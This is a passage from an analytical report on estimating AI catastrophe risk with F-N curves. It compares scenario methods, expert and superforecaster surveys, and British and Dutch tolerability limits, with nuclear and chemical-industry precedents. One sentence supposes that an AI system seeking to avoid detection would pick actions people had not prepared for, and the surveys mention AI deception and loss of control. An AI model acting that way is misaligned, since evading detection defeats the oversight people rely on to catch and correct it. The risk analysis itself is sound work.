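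The spreadsheet's second output is closer to an F-N curve. It is a table counting the scenarios in each combination of severity and likelihood. Suppose a one-year assessment finds three scenarios with 700 or more deaths, each with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and one scenario with 40,000 or more deaths and a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the scenarios don't overlap, F(40,000) is between 0.0001 and 0.001, and F(700) is between 0.0031 and 0.031. Assessors can also give one scenario several pairs of severity and likelihood, which gives a rough distribution of deaths for that scenario.

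When members of a team still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues tell them to keep the highest well-supported estimate, to avoid underestimating the risk. The resulting curve would therefore be neither a mean nor a median. This approach makes sense for a warning system, but adding many such estimates could put the curve well above what anyone on the team believes. When the paper was published, a first group of users was testing an early version of the spreadsheet.

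### Scenarios missing from the list

All these calculations cover only the scenarios someone has listed. In a Bayesian network, analysts can allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, which is the chance that an event happens in some way the diagram doesn't show. If the computer system above had a third, overlooked way in with a 0.1 chance of success, the attacker's overall chance would be 0.50 instead of 0.44. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity. They also say their selection of scenarios may favour historically common ones over new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars, but they think this is probably acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

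The equivalent of a leak in an F-N curve is an extra scenario called "everything else", which stands for whatever the developer has missed. Suppose the imaginary developer adds this as scenario D, with the same numbers as the original C. F(10) rises by 0.4 percent and F(100,000) by 31 percent. Unlisted scenarios that are rare but deadly hardly affect the left of the curve, where accident records might reveal the omission.

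*Dark Speculation* describes a way to find the missing scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each story's yearly frequency and average loss. The writers then produce another story, and the process repeats for as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

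Carpenter and colleagues take the idea from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The insurers mainly estimate losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also ask underwriters to estimate frequencies, which is a harder task.

In the model, each story contributes its frequency multiplied by its average loss. An analyst who skips this process might still think of some of the stories. Suppose a disaster has a frequency of 0.001 a year and would kill 50,000 people on average, or 50 expected deaths a year. If the analyst has a 20 percent chance of thinking of it unaided, the estimate will be, on average, 40 deaths a year too low.

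Separating the two groups should also prevent exaggeration. A writer may become convinced by a frightening story, but an underwriter who had no part in writing it can give it a frequency close to zero. This works only if the underwriters are better at judging frequency than the writers. If they are just as anxious, the process can produce a worse estimate than an analyst who never heard the story would make.

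Detail makes a story easier to assess but makes its frequency harder to interpret. The Atlanta story specifies the street corner, the wind and the time of day, and an attack that matches all of them is almost impossible. Suppose a type of attack has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year and could happen in 1,000 equally likely ways. If the underwriters assess only the three ways that the writers describe, the total frequency is 3 in a million a year. The underwriters need to assess the whole family of attacks that each story represents, and someone has to check that no two families overlap.

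With a frequency for each family, the developer could draw a curve much like the staircase for the chemical plant, with one step per family. As with the cyberattack method, the developer would need to know how the number of deaths could vary within each family, as well as the average. Carpenter and colleagues present a theoretical model and give no estimates for actual AI risks.

The model has a term for events that nobody has imagined, but the term has no numerical value. The process can shrink this group only by moving events out of it. A developer could recalculate F(100,000) after each round of stories to see how much it added. If the additions remain large, the list is incomplete, but shrinking additions may mean either that the list is nearly complete or that the writers have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers tend to imagine disasters similar to ones they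 already know, and that someone who has been through the process may become overconfident about what remains.

An AI system that wanted to avoid detection might also choose actions that people had not prepared for. Keeping some scenarios secret could help, but then readers could not check part of the published curve.

### What each method provides and what developers lack

| Method | Likelihood | Harm | Combining scenarios | Main gap for an F-N curve |
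|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Attempts per year and the chance of each step | Dollars for cyberattacks | No total across all scenarios | Deaths and how they vary between attacks |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Bands, mostly a factor of ten wide | Six bands of deaths | Highest risk level, plus a count of scenarios | A sum of frequencies |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Yearly frequency of each story | Average loss for each story | Adds expected losses | How losses vary within each story |

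A developer could combine the three methods, using the second method's list to search widely for scenarios, the first method's networks to estimate the most important ones in detail, and separate teams of writers and underwriters to look for what was missing. The developer would still lack several inputs.

The first quantity to estimate is how often people attempt an attack. A developer can test whether its model helps with an attack, but the number of groups that want to attack depends on factors outside the company. That number may also rise as attacks get easier, which Murray and colleagues expect but leave out of their calculations. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, AI is of little use to attackers, who make one attempt a year with a 0.001 chance of success. In the other, AI is very useful, and they make ten attempts a year, each with a 0.01 chance of success. Multiplying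 the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives 0.030 successful attacks a year, but the correct figure is 0.051, found by calculating the rate in each case and then averaging.

For cyberattacks, security firms and large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon may have some of the missing data. For biological weapons, the scarcity of recent attacks puts an upper limit on their frequency, but that limit is consistent with both 1 in 1,000 a year and 1 in a million. For loss of control, there are no past events without AI to use as a starting point.

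Developers also have little basis for choosing a distribution of deaths, and may have to borrow one from another hazard. In the example, an attack in scenario B that kills at least 1,000 people has a 20 percent chance of killing at least 100,000. This is a slope of 0.35 on an F-N diagram, close to the 0.34 that Corral fitted to historical epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a slope of about 0.62 to the same epidemics. Using their slope would reduce the chance to 6 percent and lower F(100,000) for all three scenarios from 0.00029 to 0.00015. Both slopes might not apply to a deliberate attack, since attackers may choose a pathogen because it is deadly and doctors may respond with better tools than they had in the past.

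## Published AI forecasts set against the British and Dutch limits

Besides building scenarios, a developer or regulator can ask people how likely an AI disaster of a given size is. Several groups have published such forecasts, and each gives a rough point on an F-N diagram.

### Two points from an expert panel

The most useful recent forecasts come from a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results for 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

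The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, which would kill more than 10 percent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and at 5 percent if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

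To compare these forecasts with limits on yearly frequency, we can rearrange the formula p = 1 − exp(−Ft) into

F = −ln(1 − p)/t.

The forecasts cover about 24.5 years. For the smaller event, F is 0.968/24.5, or about 0.04 a year.

| Forecast to the end of 2050 | Deaths, N | Probability | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event | 50, or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 1 in 25 years |
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | About 800 million | 1% | 1 in 2,400 years |
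| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | About 800 million | 5% | 1 in 480 years |

The first frequency is about 200 times the British limit for 50 deaths and almost 100,000 times the former Dutch one. Even the public's forecast is about 90 times the British limit. HSE never meant its criterion to cover 800 million deaths, but at that number the line F(N) = 0.01/N would allow one catastrophe every 80 billion years.

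The curve between the two points is flat. Deaths rise by a factor of 16 million, but the frequency falls by a factor of only 96 with slow progress and 19 with rapid progress. The slopes are therefore 0.28 and 0.18 respectively, flatter than Corral's 0.34 for epidemics and Clauset's 0.53 for wars. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that between 1 and 5 of every 100 AI disasters with at least 50 deaths would kill a tenth of humanity. With the slope for wars, the share would be about 1 in 6,600.

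On such a flat curve, nearly all the expected deaths come from the largest disasters. If we draw a straight line between the points on logarithmic axes and end the curve at 800 million deaths, expected deaths are about 450,000 a year with slow progress and 2 million with rapid progress. Disasters that kill fewer than a million people account for about 0.2 percent of the first figure and 0.07 percent of the second.

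The straight line is only a guess. The experts most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which may have little in common with whatever could kill a tenth of humanity. The real curve might fall steeply after 50 deaths and then stay almost level. If AI progress is slow, the two points are consistent with anything from about 330,000 to 32 million expected deaths a year, even if no catastrophe kills more than 800 million people.

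### How far the comparison with the limits holds

The British limit applies to a single site, while the forecast covers every AI system in the world. The factor of 200 between them therefore does not show that AI is 200 times more dangerous than a chemical plant. Two hundred chemical sites at the limit would together have accidents with 50 or more deaths at the forecast frequency, and Britain alone has about 1,400 major hazard sites. If five AI developers were equally responsible for the forecast risk, each would be at about 40 times the limit.

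Dividing up the risk makes much less difference for the largest death tolls. If 1,400 sites each had a full limit of 0.01/N, together they would be allowed one accident with 800 million deaths every 57 million years. The panel forecasts that, if AI progress is slow, AI would cause that many deaths once in 2,400 years.

The 62 percent forecast also includes events that cost $100 billion but kill fewer than 50 people, so the frequency for 50 deaths must be lower. It may not be much lower, because $100 billion is a high threshold, nearly five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for all of 2025. If half the forecast came from events that met only the financial threshold, the frequency for 50 deaths would still be 100 times the British limit. Such events would have to make up 99.5 percent of the forecast to bring the frequency down to the limit.

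Some of the deaths might also fall outside what the limits were meant to cover. Experts named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as another likely source of a major event, but HSE's criterion covers industrial accidents, not acts of war.

The slope has a different problem. The 62 percent at one end is unconditional, while the 1 and 5 percent at the other each assume a particular rate of AI progress. Experts who assumed rapid progress would probably also have given the smaller event a higher chance, but even 95 percent would raise the slope only from 0.18 to 0.25.

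An unconditional forecast of the catastrophe requires the probability of each scenario. If slow progress had a 70 percent chance and rapid progress 30 percent, with nothing in between, the result would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2 percent. The panel's organisers have asked about the rate of progress before, but the blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misunderstood the question, and recommended asking for the probability directly. The organisers changed their description of the question but said their main findings still held.

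Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. If three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 30 percent, the median is 1 percent but the mean is 10.4 percent. Since expected deaths depend on the mean, estimates based on the panel's medians could be much too low. The median forecasts on the two questions may also come from different experts, so perhaps nobody on the panel believes the curve we have drawn.

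The last assumption is that the frequency stays constant until 2050. For the smaller event, the panel's answers on timing support this. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50 percent chance it would happen by 2035. Combined with the 62 percent, this gives a 31 percent chance by the end of 2035, which implies a frequency of 0.039 a year until then and 0.040 a year afterwards.

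The implied frequency of the larger catastrophe changes over time. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gave it a 0.08 percent chance of happening by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the chances for the same years were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

| Period | Yearly frequency, slow progress | Yearly frequency, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
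| 2031 to 2050 | 0.0005 | 0.0021 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

If progress is slow, a curve for the next few years would therefore have a lower tail than one for the 2040s, but if it is rapid, the two would be about the same. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10 percent of humanity. If they are right, the frequency of the largest events depends on whether smaller ones have already happened, so the conversion formula no longer applies.

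### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A second survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), gives a higher frequency for a much more severe outcome. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

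The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments continued as before, and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

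| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
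| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if current practices continued. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and cyberattack. They estimated that pragmatic measures would reduce this to about 12 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

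Saeri and colleagues wrote that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing American guidelines for dam safety. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's co-author Neil Thompson made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation.

If the harm were deaths, this claim would be an understatement. A 10 percent chance over five years is a frequency of 0.021 a year. That is about 100 times the British limit for an accident with 50 deaths at a chemical site, and 2,100 times ONR's limit for an accident with 100 deaths at a nuclear site. For a million deaths, it is about 2 million times the frequency allowed by the line 0.01/N. Spreading the risk over many sites or companies would not close a gap that large.

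The claim is much harder to assess for the other kinds of harm, because the British and Dutch limits apply only to deaths. They give no basis for judging whether a 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion, or of a total surveillance state, is tolerable.

### Why the two surveys cannot share a curve

The 21.5 percent forecast for dangerous capabilities converts to −ln(0.785)/5, or 0.048 a year. If we plotted this at a million deaths, it would be higher than the other panel's 0.04 at 50 deaths. An F-N curve can never rise as the number of deaths increases, so it cannot pass through both points.

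The forecasts conflict even without the conversion to yearly frequencies. The first panel's answers imply about a 16 percent chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from just one of the 24 risks, by a date about a year earlier.

Sampling error does not resolve the discrepancy either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Delphi figure runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, and its lower end converts to 0.037 a year, just below the panel's 0.04. But frequencies that close at 50 and a million deaths would mean that nearly every AI disaster that killed 50 people went on to kill a million.

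A more likely explanation is that the Delphi figure mostly reflects harms other than mass deaths. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says experts were told to rate an outcome by the highest level that any kind of harm reached. An expert who expected AI to create a total surveillance state without killing anyone would therefore have rated the outcome catastrophic. If only a tenth of the 21.5 percent involved more than a million deaths, the frequency at a million deaths would be 0.004 a year, which is close to the values on the straight line through the other panel's two points (0.003 with slow progress and 0.007 with rapid progress).

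Both surveys set the financial threshold at $100 billion, so financial losses alone would not explain the difference if both counted them in the same way. But the Delphi question asked about the level of harm over five years and did not require a single event, so some experts added up many small harms. One expert assessing false information pointed to scams that already cost Australia about $10 billion a year, and doubted that the worldwide cost of AI misinformation could stay below $100 billion over five years. Another argued that dangerous capabilities had already caused severe harm, because AI-enhanced drones had added thousands of casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. An F-N curve would normally count each scam or drone strike as a separate event.

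The Delphi study also reports means, while the other panel reports medians. If eight of ten experts gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and two gave 87.5 percent, the mean would be 21.5 percent but the median only 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so using the mean rather than the median could change the result a great deal. The five levels may also have influenced the answers, since an expert with no clear view who spread the points evenly would give each level 20 percent.

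Finally, the participants differed. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, who rated only subjects they knew. The researchers acknowledged that these specialists may be more worried than other experts. An earlier study shows how much the choice of participants can matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people with opposing views discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median forecast was 20 percent among those concerned about AI and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

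The surveys do not show how much of the gap each difference accounts for. The surveys measure different things, so their results cannot be averaged into one curve.

### Earlier forecasts at other death levels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked the same groups to forecast the chances of two levels of harm from AI, measured only in deaths. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters discussed their answers in teams between June and October and received incentives for accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2050, and a 1.1 percent chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster put these chances at 0.73 and 0.03 percent.

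Between these two levels, the number of deaths rises about tenfold, from 800 million to nearly everyone. The experts' frequency falls by a factor of 4.6, a slope of 0.67, and the superforecasters' falls by a factor of 24, a slope of 1.4. Each pair forms a valid segment of an F-N curve, but the superforecasters' segment is about twice as steep.

The tournament's forecasts for 2030 put the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity at only 0.35 percent among experts and 0.01 percent among superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues pointed out that their own threshold, a million deaths, was lower. If the difference in thresholds fully explained the tournament's lower forecasts, the curve's slope between a million and 800 million deaths would have to be between 0.7 and 1.2. This is possible, but the 2026 panel's answers imply a much flatter curve.

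In October 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in at least one of the next ten years. The six individual answers ranged from 1 to 40 percent. Their ordinary mean was 17 percent, but the group used an averaging method that gives less weight to high values. One member also cited a forecast from the website Metaculus of a 25 percent chance that AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032.

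| Forecast | Harm | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 0.04 |
| Metaculus, 2024 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | About 0.04 |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or other catastrophic harm | 0.048 |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | Over 1 million deaths in a year | 0.011 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity | 0.0018 |
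| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity | 0.0003 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity | 0.0004 (slow) to 0.0021 (rapid) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.0004 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.00001 |

The three rows that include financial losses have almost the same frequency, although their death thresholds range from 50 to a million. Many respondents may have been thinking mainly about money. Only the rows that count deaths alone belong on an F-N diagram, and none of them falls between 50 and a million deaths, the range where the British and Dutch limits apply.

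### Questions that would produce a usable curve

A survey designed for this purpose would ask the same people about deaths alone, at perhaps six levels: 50, 1,000, 100,000, 10 million, 800 million and everyone. It would define what counts as one event and how long afterwards to count deaths. Respondents would estimate how many such events they expect per year, because the probability of at least one event gives little information about how often small disasters might recur.

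The survey could prevent rising curves by asking how often events with at least 50 deaths will occur, and then what share of the events at each threshold will also reach the next. Suppose a respondent expects 0.02 events a year with at least 50 deaths. She thinks 20 percent of these would kill at least 1,000 people, and that 20 percent of those would kill at least 100,000. Her frequencies are then 0.02, 0.004 and 0.0008 a year. Each frequency is the previous one multiplied by a share no greater than one, so her curve cannot rise. If no respondent's curve rises, the group's mean and median curves cannot rise either.

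The organisers should publish each respondent's full curve, without names, so that readers can calculate means, medians and the spread of opinion. If they also ask about scenarios such as rapid progress, they need each respondent to estimate the probability of every scenario and to answer at every death level within it. Readers could then combine a respondent's conditional curves into one unconditional curve.

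To compare forecasts with a limit on one developer, the questions must also be about that developer's systems rather than AI worldwide. An earlier study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to this, because it asked directly about yearly risk and about specific abilities of language models. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 percent a year to 1.5 percent if models gained certain abilities. A developer could ask the same pair of questions about its own model at each death level. The answers would give the curves with and without the model that it needs to show added risk.

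## Whether reported tail probabilities could be trusted

The right-hand end of an AI developer's curve would give frequencies for disasters that have never happened. The US nuclear regulator published curves of this kind in 1975 but withdrew its support for the summary containing them just over three years later. Nuclear regulators still use the method behind the curves.

### The reactor curves of 1975

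The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, had already tried to show how unlikely a reactor disaster was. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the commission's successor, the commission updated its 1957 study of reactor accidents in 1965 and found that the consequences could be even worse because reactors had grown. It then hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident. The estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million a year to 1 in 10 million billion a year. At the lower estimate, a reactor would have a major accident about once in 700,000 times the age of the universe. The commission did not trust the estimates and never published the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission promised a new study instead.

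Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. His team traced how pump failures, valve failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident, estimated the probability of each, and calculated how often each combination would occur. Engineers now call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

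The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, presented its results as F-N curves in the executive summary. One chart compared 100 reactors with fires, explosions, dam failures, toxic releases and air crashes, and another compared them with earthquakes, hurricanes and tornadoes. In both, the reactors' curve was far below the others. According to the summary, other events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

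The charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer. The team said it had no comparable data on delayed deaths from other disasters. A note gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of 5 in either direction, and the uncertainty for the largest recorded disasters of other kinds as a factor of 5 upwards and 20 downwards. The team was therefore claiming more precision for reactor accidents that had never happened than for these recorded disasters.

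### The Lewis review and the regulator's retreat

After a congressional committee complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the regulator asked seven experts with differing views on nuclear safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". They could not say by how much, or even whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

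Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had not allowed for operators improvising in an emergency, which made its estimates too high. It had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safety systems at once, and this made the estimates too low. The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. Some calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly, and the team had ignored or evaded some valid criticism of its draft.

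The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Its staff could show the curves beside other risks only if they also showed the wide uncertainty. Staff could still use the method to compare designs and work out which accidents mattered most.

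Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and coolant slowly leaked out. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks mattered more than the large pipe breaks that safety work had focused on. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding. The study's overall risk figure, its least reliable result, had received the publicity, while the more useful finding about small leaks had changed little. However, the study did not predict the exact sequence of failures, and it had examined a different reactor design.

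Researchers then filled many of the gaps with work on earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a successor study of five plants, which used 15 more years of data. The commission had set up a special committee in 1989 for an outside review of the draft. Bartel reports that the results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely.

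The original numbers may even have been too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, estimated that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. This would mean that the study overstated its certainty as well as the risk.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

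A later European project tested how much a risk estimate depends on who makes it. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared analyses of the same ammonia store by seven teams, including Britain's HSE and the Dutch research institute TNO. The teams had the same documents, visited the site together and agreed on some common assumptions. The organisers invented a dense population around the store so that differences between the teams' results would be clear.

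Six teams produced F-N curves. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, or 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The former Dutch line allows 10 deaths at that frequency, so every team would have judged the store too dangerous. But for the lowest estimate, the frequency is 4 times the Dutch limit for that number of deaths, and for the highest it is 40,000 times.

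Under the British line, F(N) = 0.01/N, whether the store passed at this point on the curve would have depended on which team the operator hired. A frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year is a fiftieth of the limit at 20 deaths and twice the limit at 2,000.

The teams differed even more on individual failures. For a broken connection between an ammonia lorry and its unloading arm, the highest estimate was about 25,000 times the lowest. Estimates differed partly because the teams made different basic assumptions. For one pipe, they assumed lengths from 5 to 1,500 metres, and only some teams took into account that a pipe was in use for only part of the year. Teams that used the same source of failure data sometimes took different numbers from it.

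The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their calculations of how far a lethal concentration of gas would spread if a pressurised tank burst ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. Capability thresholds for AI don't require frequency estimates, but companies could still disagree widely about how much harm a given capability would allow.

The teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which the teams' estimates differed from one another by much more than each team's error range. A second team's curve may therefore fall outside the shaded band around one developer's curve.

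Standard methods can reduce the spread between risk estimates. In a later Dutch exercise, *Benchmark risk analysis models*, five sets of tools gave results mostly within a factor of ten of each other. The differences were larger where the official handbooks gave less guidance.

### The case against numbers for AI

The ammonia teams at least had failure records for pipes and valves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no comparable basis. They reject past frequencies, theory and a forecaster's track record as justifications for such estimates.

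Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a set of similar events. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

A reliable theory could make up for the missing events. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that could end civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can extend the curve to larger impacts. No similar physical relationship links small AI accidents to large ones.

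The remaining source of tail probabilities is judgement, and experts disagree. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even after months of discussion, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more.

Past scores are little help in choosing between forecasters of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. This forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times too likely. But if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scored higher, even with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

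The number is so large partly because luck on ordinary questions makes it harder to see the difference between the two forecasters. If both answered the same questions, that luck would affect them equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Nobody has a record that long on rare disasters, so the practical objection still applies.

Forecasters may also be biased upwards, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. The same scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose a higher probability.

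A company with a limit to meet has an incentive to understate its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the company to use outside assessors and have each one estimate only one step of a scenario. For example, one might estimate the chance that attackers obtain a pathogen, and another the chance that they manage to release it. An assessor who cannot see the total has less opportunity to manipulate it. But small biases multiply, so if five assessors each estimated 20 percent too low, the product would be 67 percent too low.

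Narayanan and Kapoor worry more broadly that people find a risk more believable when it comes with a number, even if the number is a guess. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide any. The reaction to WASH-1400 supports this concern. The report's charts placed estimates for reactors beside records of real air crashes and earthquakes, as if the two kinds of curve were equally well founded.

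This objection applies most strongly to the most severe accidents, at the far right of an AI curve. To estimate how often faulty medical advice would cause an accident with 50 deaths, a developer could use data on hospital errors. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions.

### Reasons to publish numbers anyway

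A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it has written down a probability. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies now make the value judgements in risk limits implicitly, and the same is true of probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. A company that values each death at $10 million would count the disaster as a $10 trillion loss. If it rejects the safeguard as too expensive, it is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 1 in 50,000 over the period in which the safeguard would work. Critics can examine that figure only if the company states it.

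In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies should publish such figures, even if they are guesses, and revise them as they learn more. All three are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They object that companies list the risks they have identified and treat everything else as small without saying how small. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason for a wide estimate, and that the company could justify the exclusion only by claiming that the risk was below some stated level.

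They expect honest numbers to show that continued development is reckless, so their proposal is also part of a campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that numbers will give unsupported warnings too much influence. In 1975 the numbers made nuclear power look safer. A published curve could make a risk look larger or smaller than it is, and readers can find out whether it does by examining how it was calculated.

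A regulator can reconcile the two positions by requiring a company to publish its estimate and reasoning without using the estimate to decide whether a model can be released. If two assessors' estimates of a disaster's probability differ a thousandfold, their written reasoning may show that nearly all of the difference comes from how many groups they think would attempt an attack. They can then look for evidence on that question. They couldn't find the source of their disagreement from two unexplained forecasts, or from the words "low" and "very low".

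### How much evidence a low frequency needs

A clean record can rule out a high frequency, but it takes a long time to rule out a low one. By the earlier formula for converting frequencies into probabilities, the chance of seeing no events in T years at a frequency of F is exp(−FT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives FT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. At any frequency above

3/T,

there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no events. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. The true frequency may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

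The next table shows how many years without an accident it would take to confirm some of the British and Dutch limits.

| Limit | Permitted frequency per year | Years needed at one site | Years needed at 1,400 similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| British criterion, 50 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 11 |
| Former Dutch line, 10 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 214 |
| Former Dutch line, 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 2.1 million |

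Combining data from many sites makes the British criterion testable within a working life, although the result is an average that could hide a few dangerous plants. It does little to make the strictest limits testable. Lewis and colleagues noted that a member of their group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the reactor method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a meltdown was well below the upper bound set by experience.

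The record for AI is much shorter. If AI caused no disaster of a given size for ten years, the upper limit on the frequency of such disasters would be 0.3 a year. The expert panel's forecast for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was about 0.04 a year. At that frequency, there is a 67 percent chance of no such event in a decade, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Rejecting the forecast at 95 percent confidence would take 75 years without such an event.

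Even that assumes that AI is as dangerous in the first year as in the last. If a developer replaces its model every ten weeks and counts only experience with the current one, the upper limit is about 16 disasters a year.

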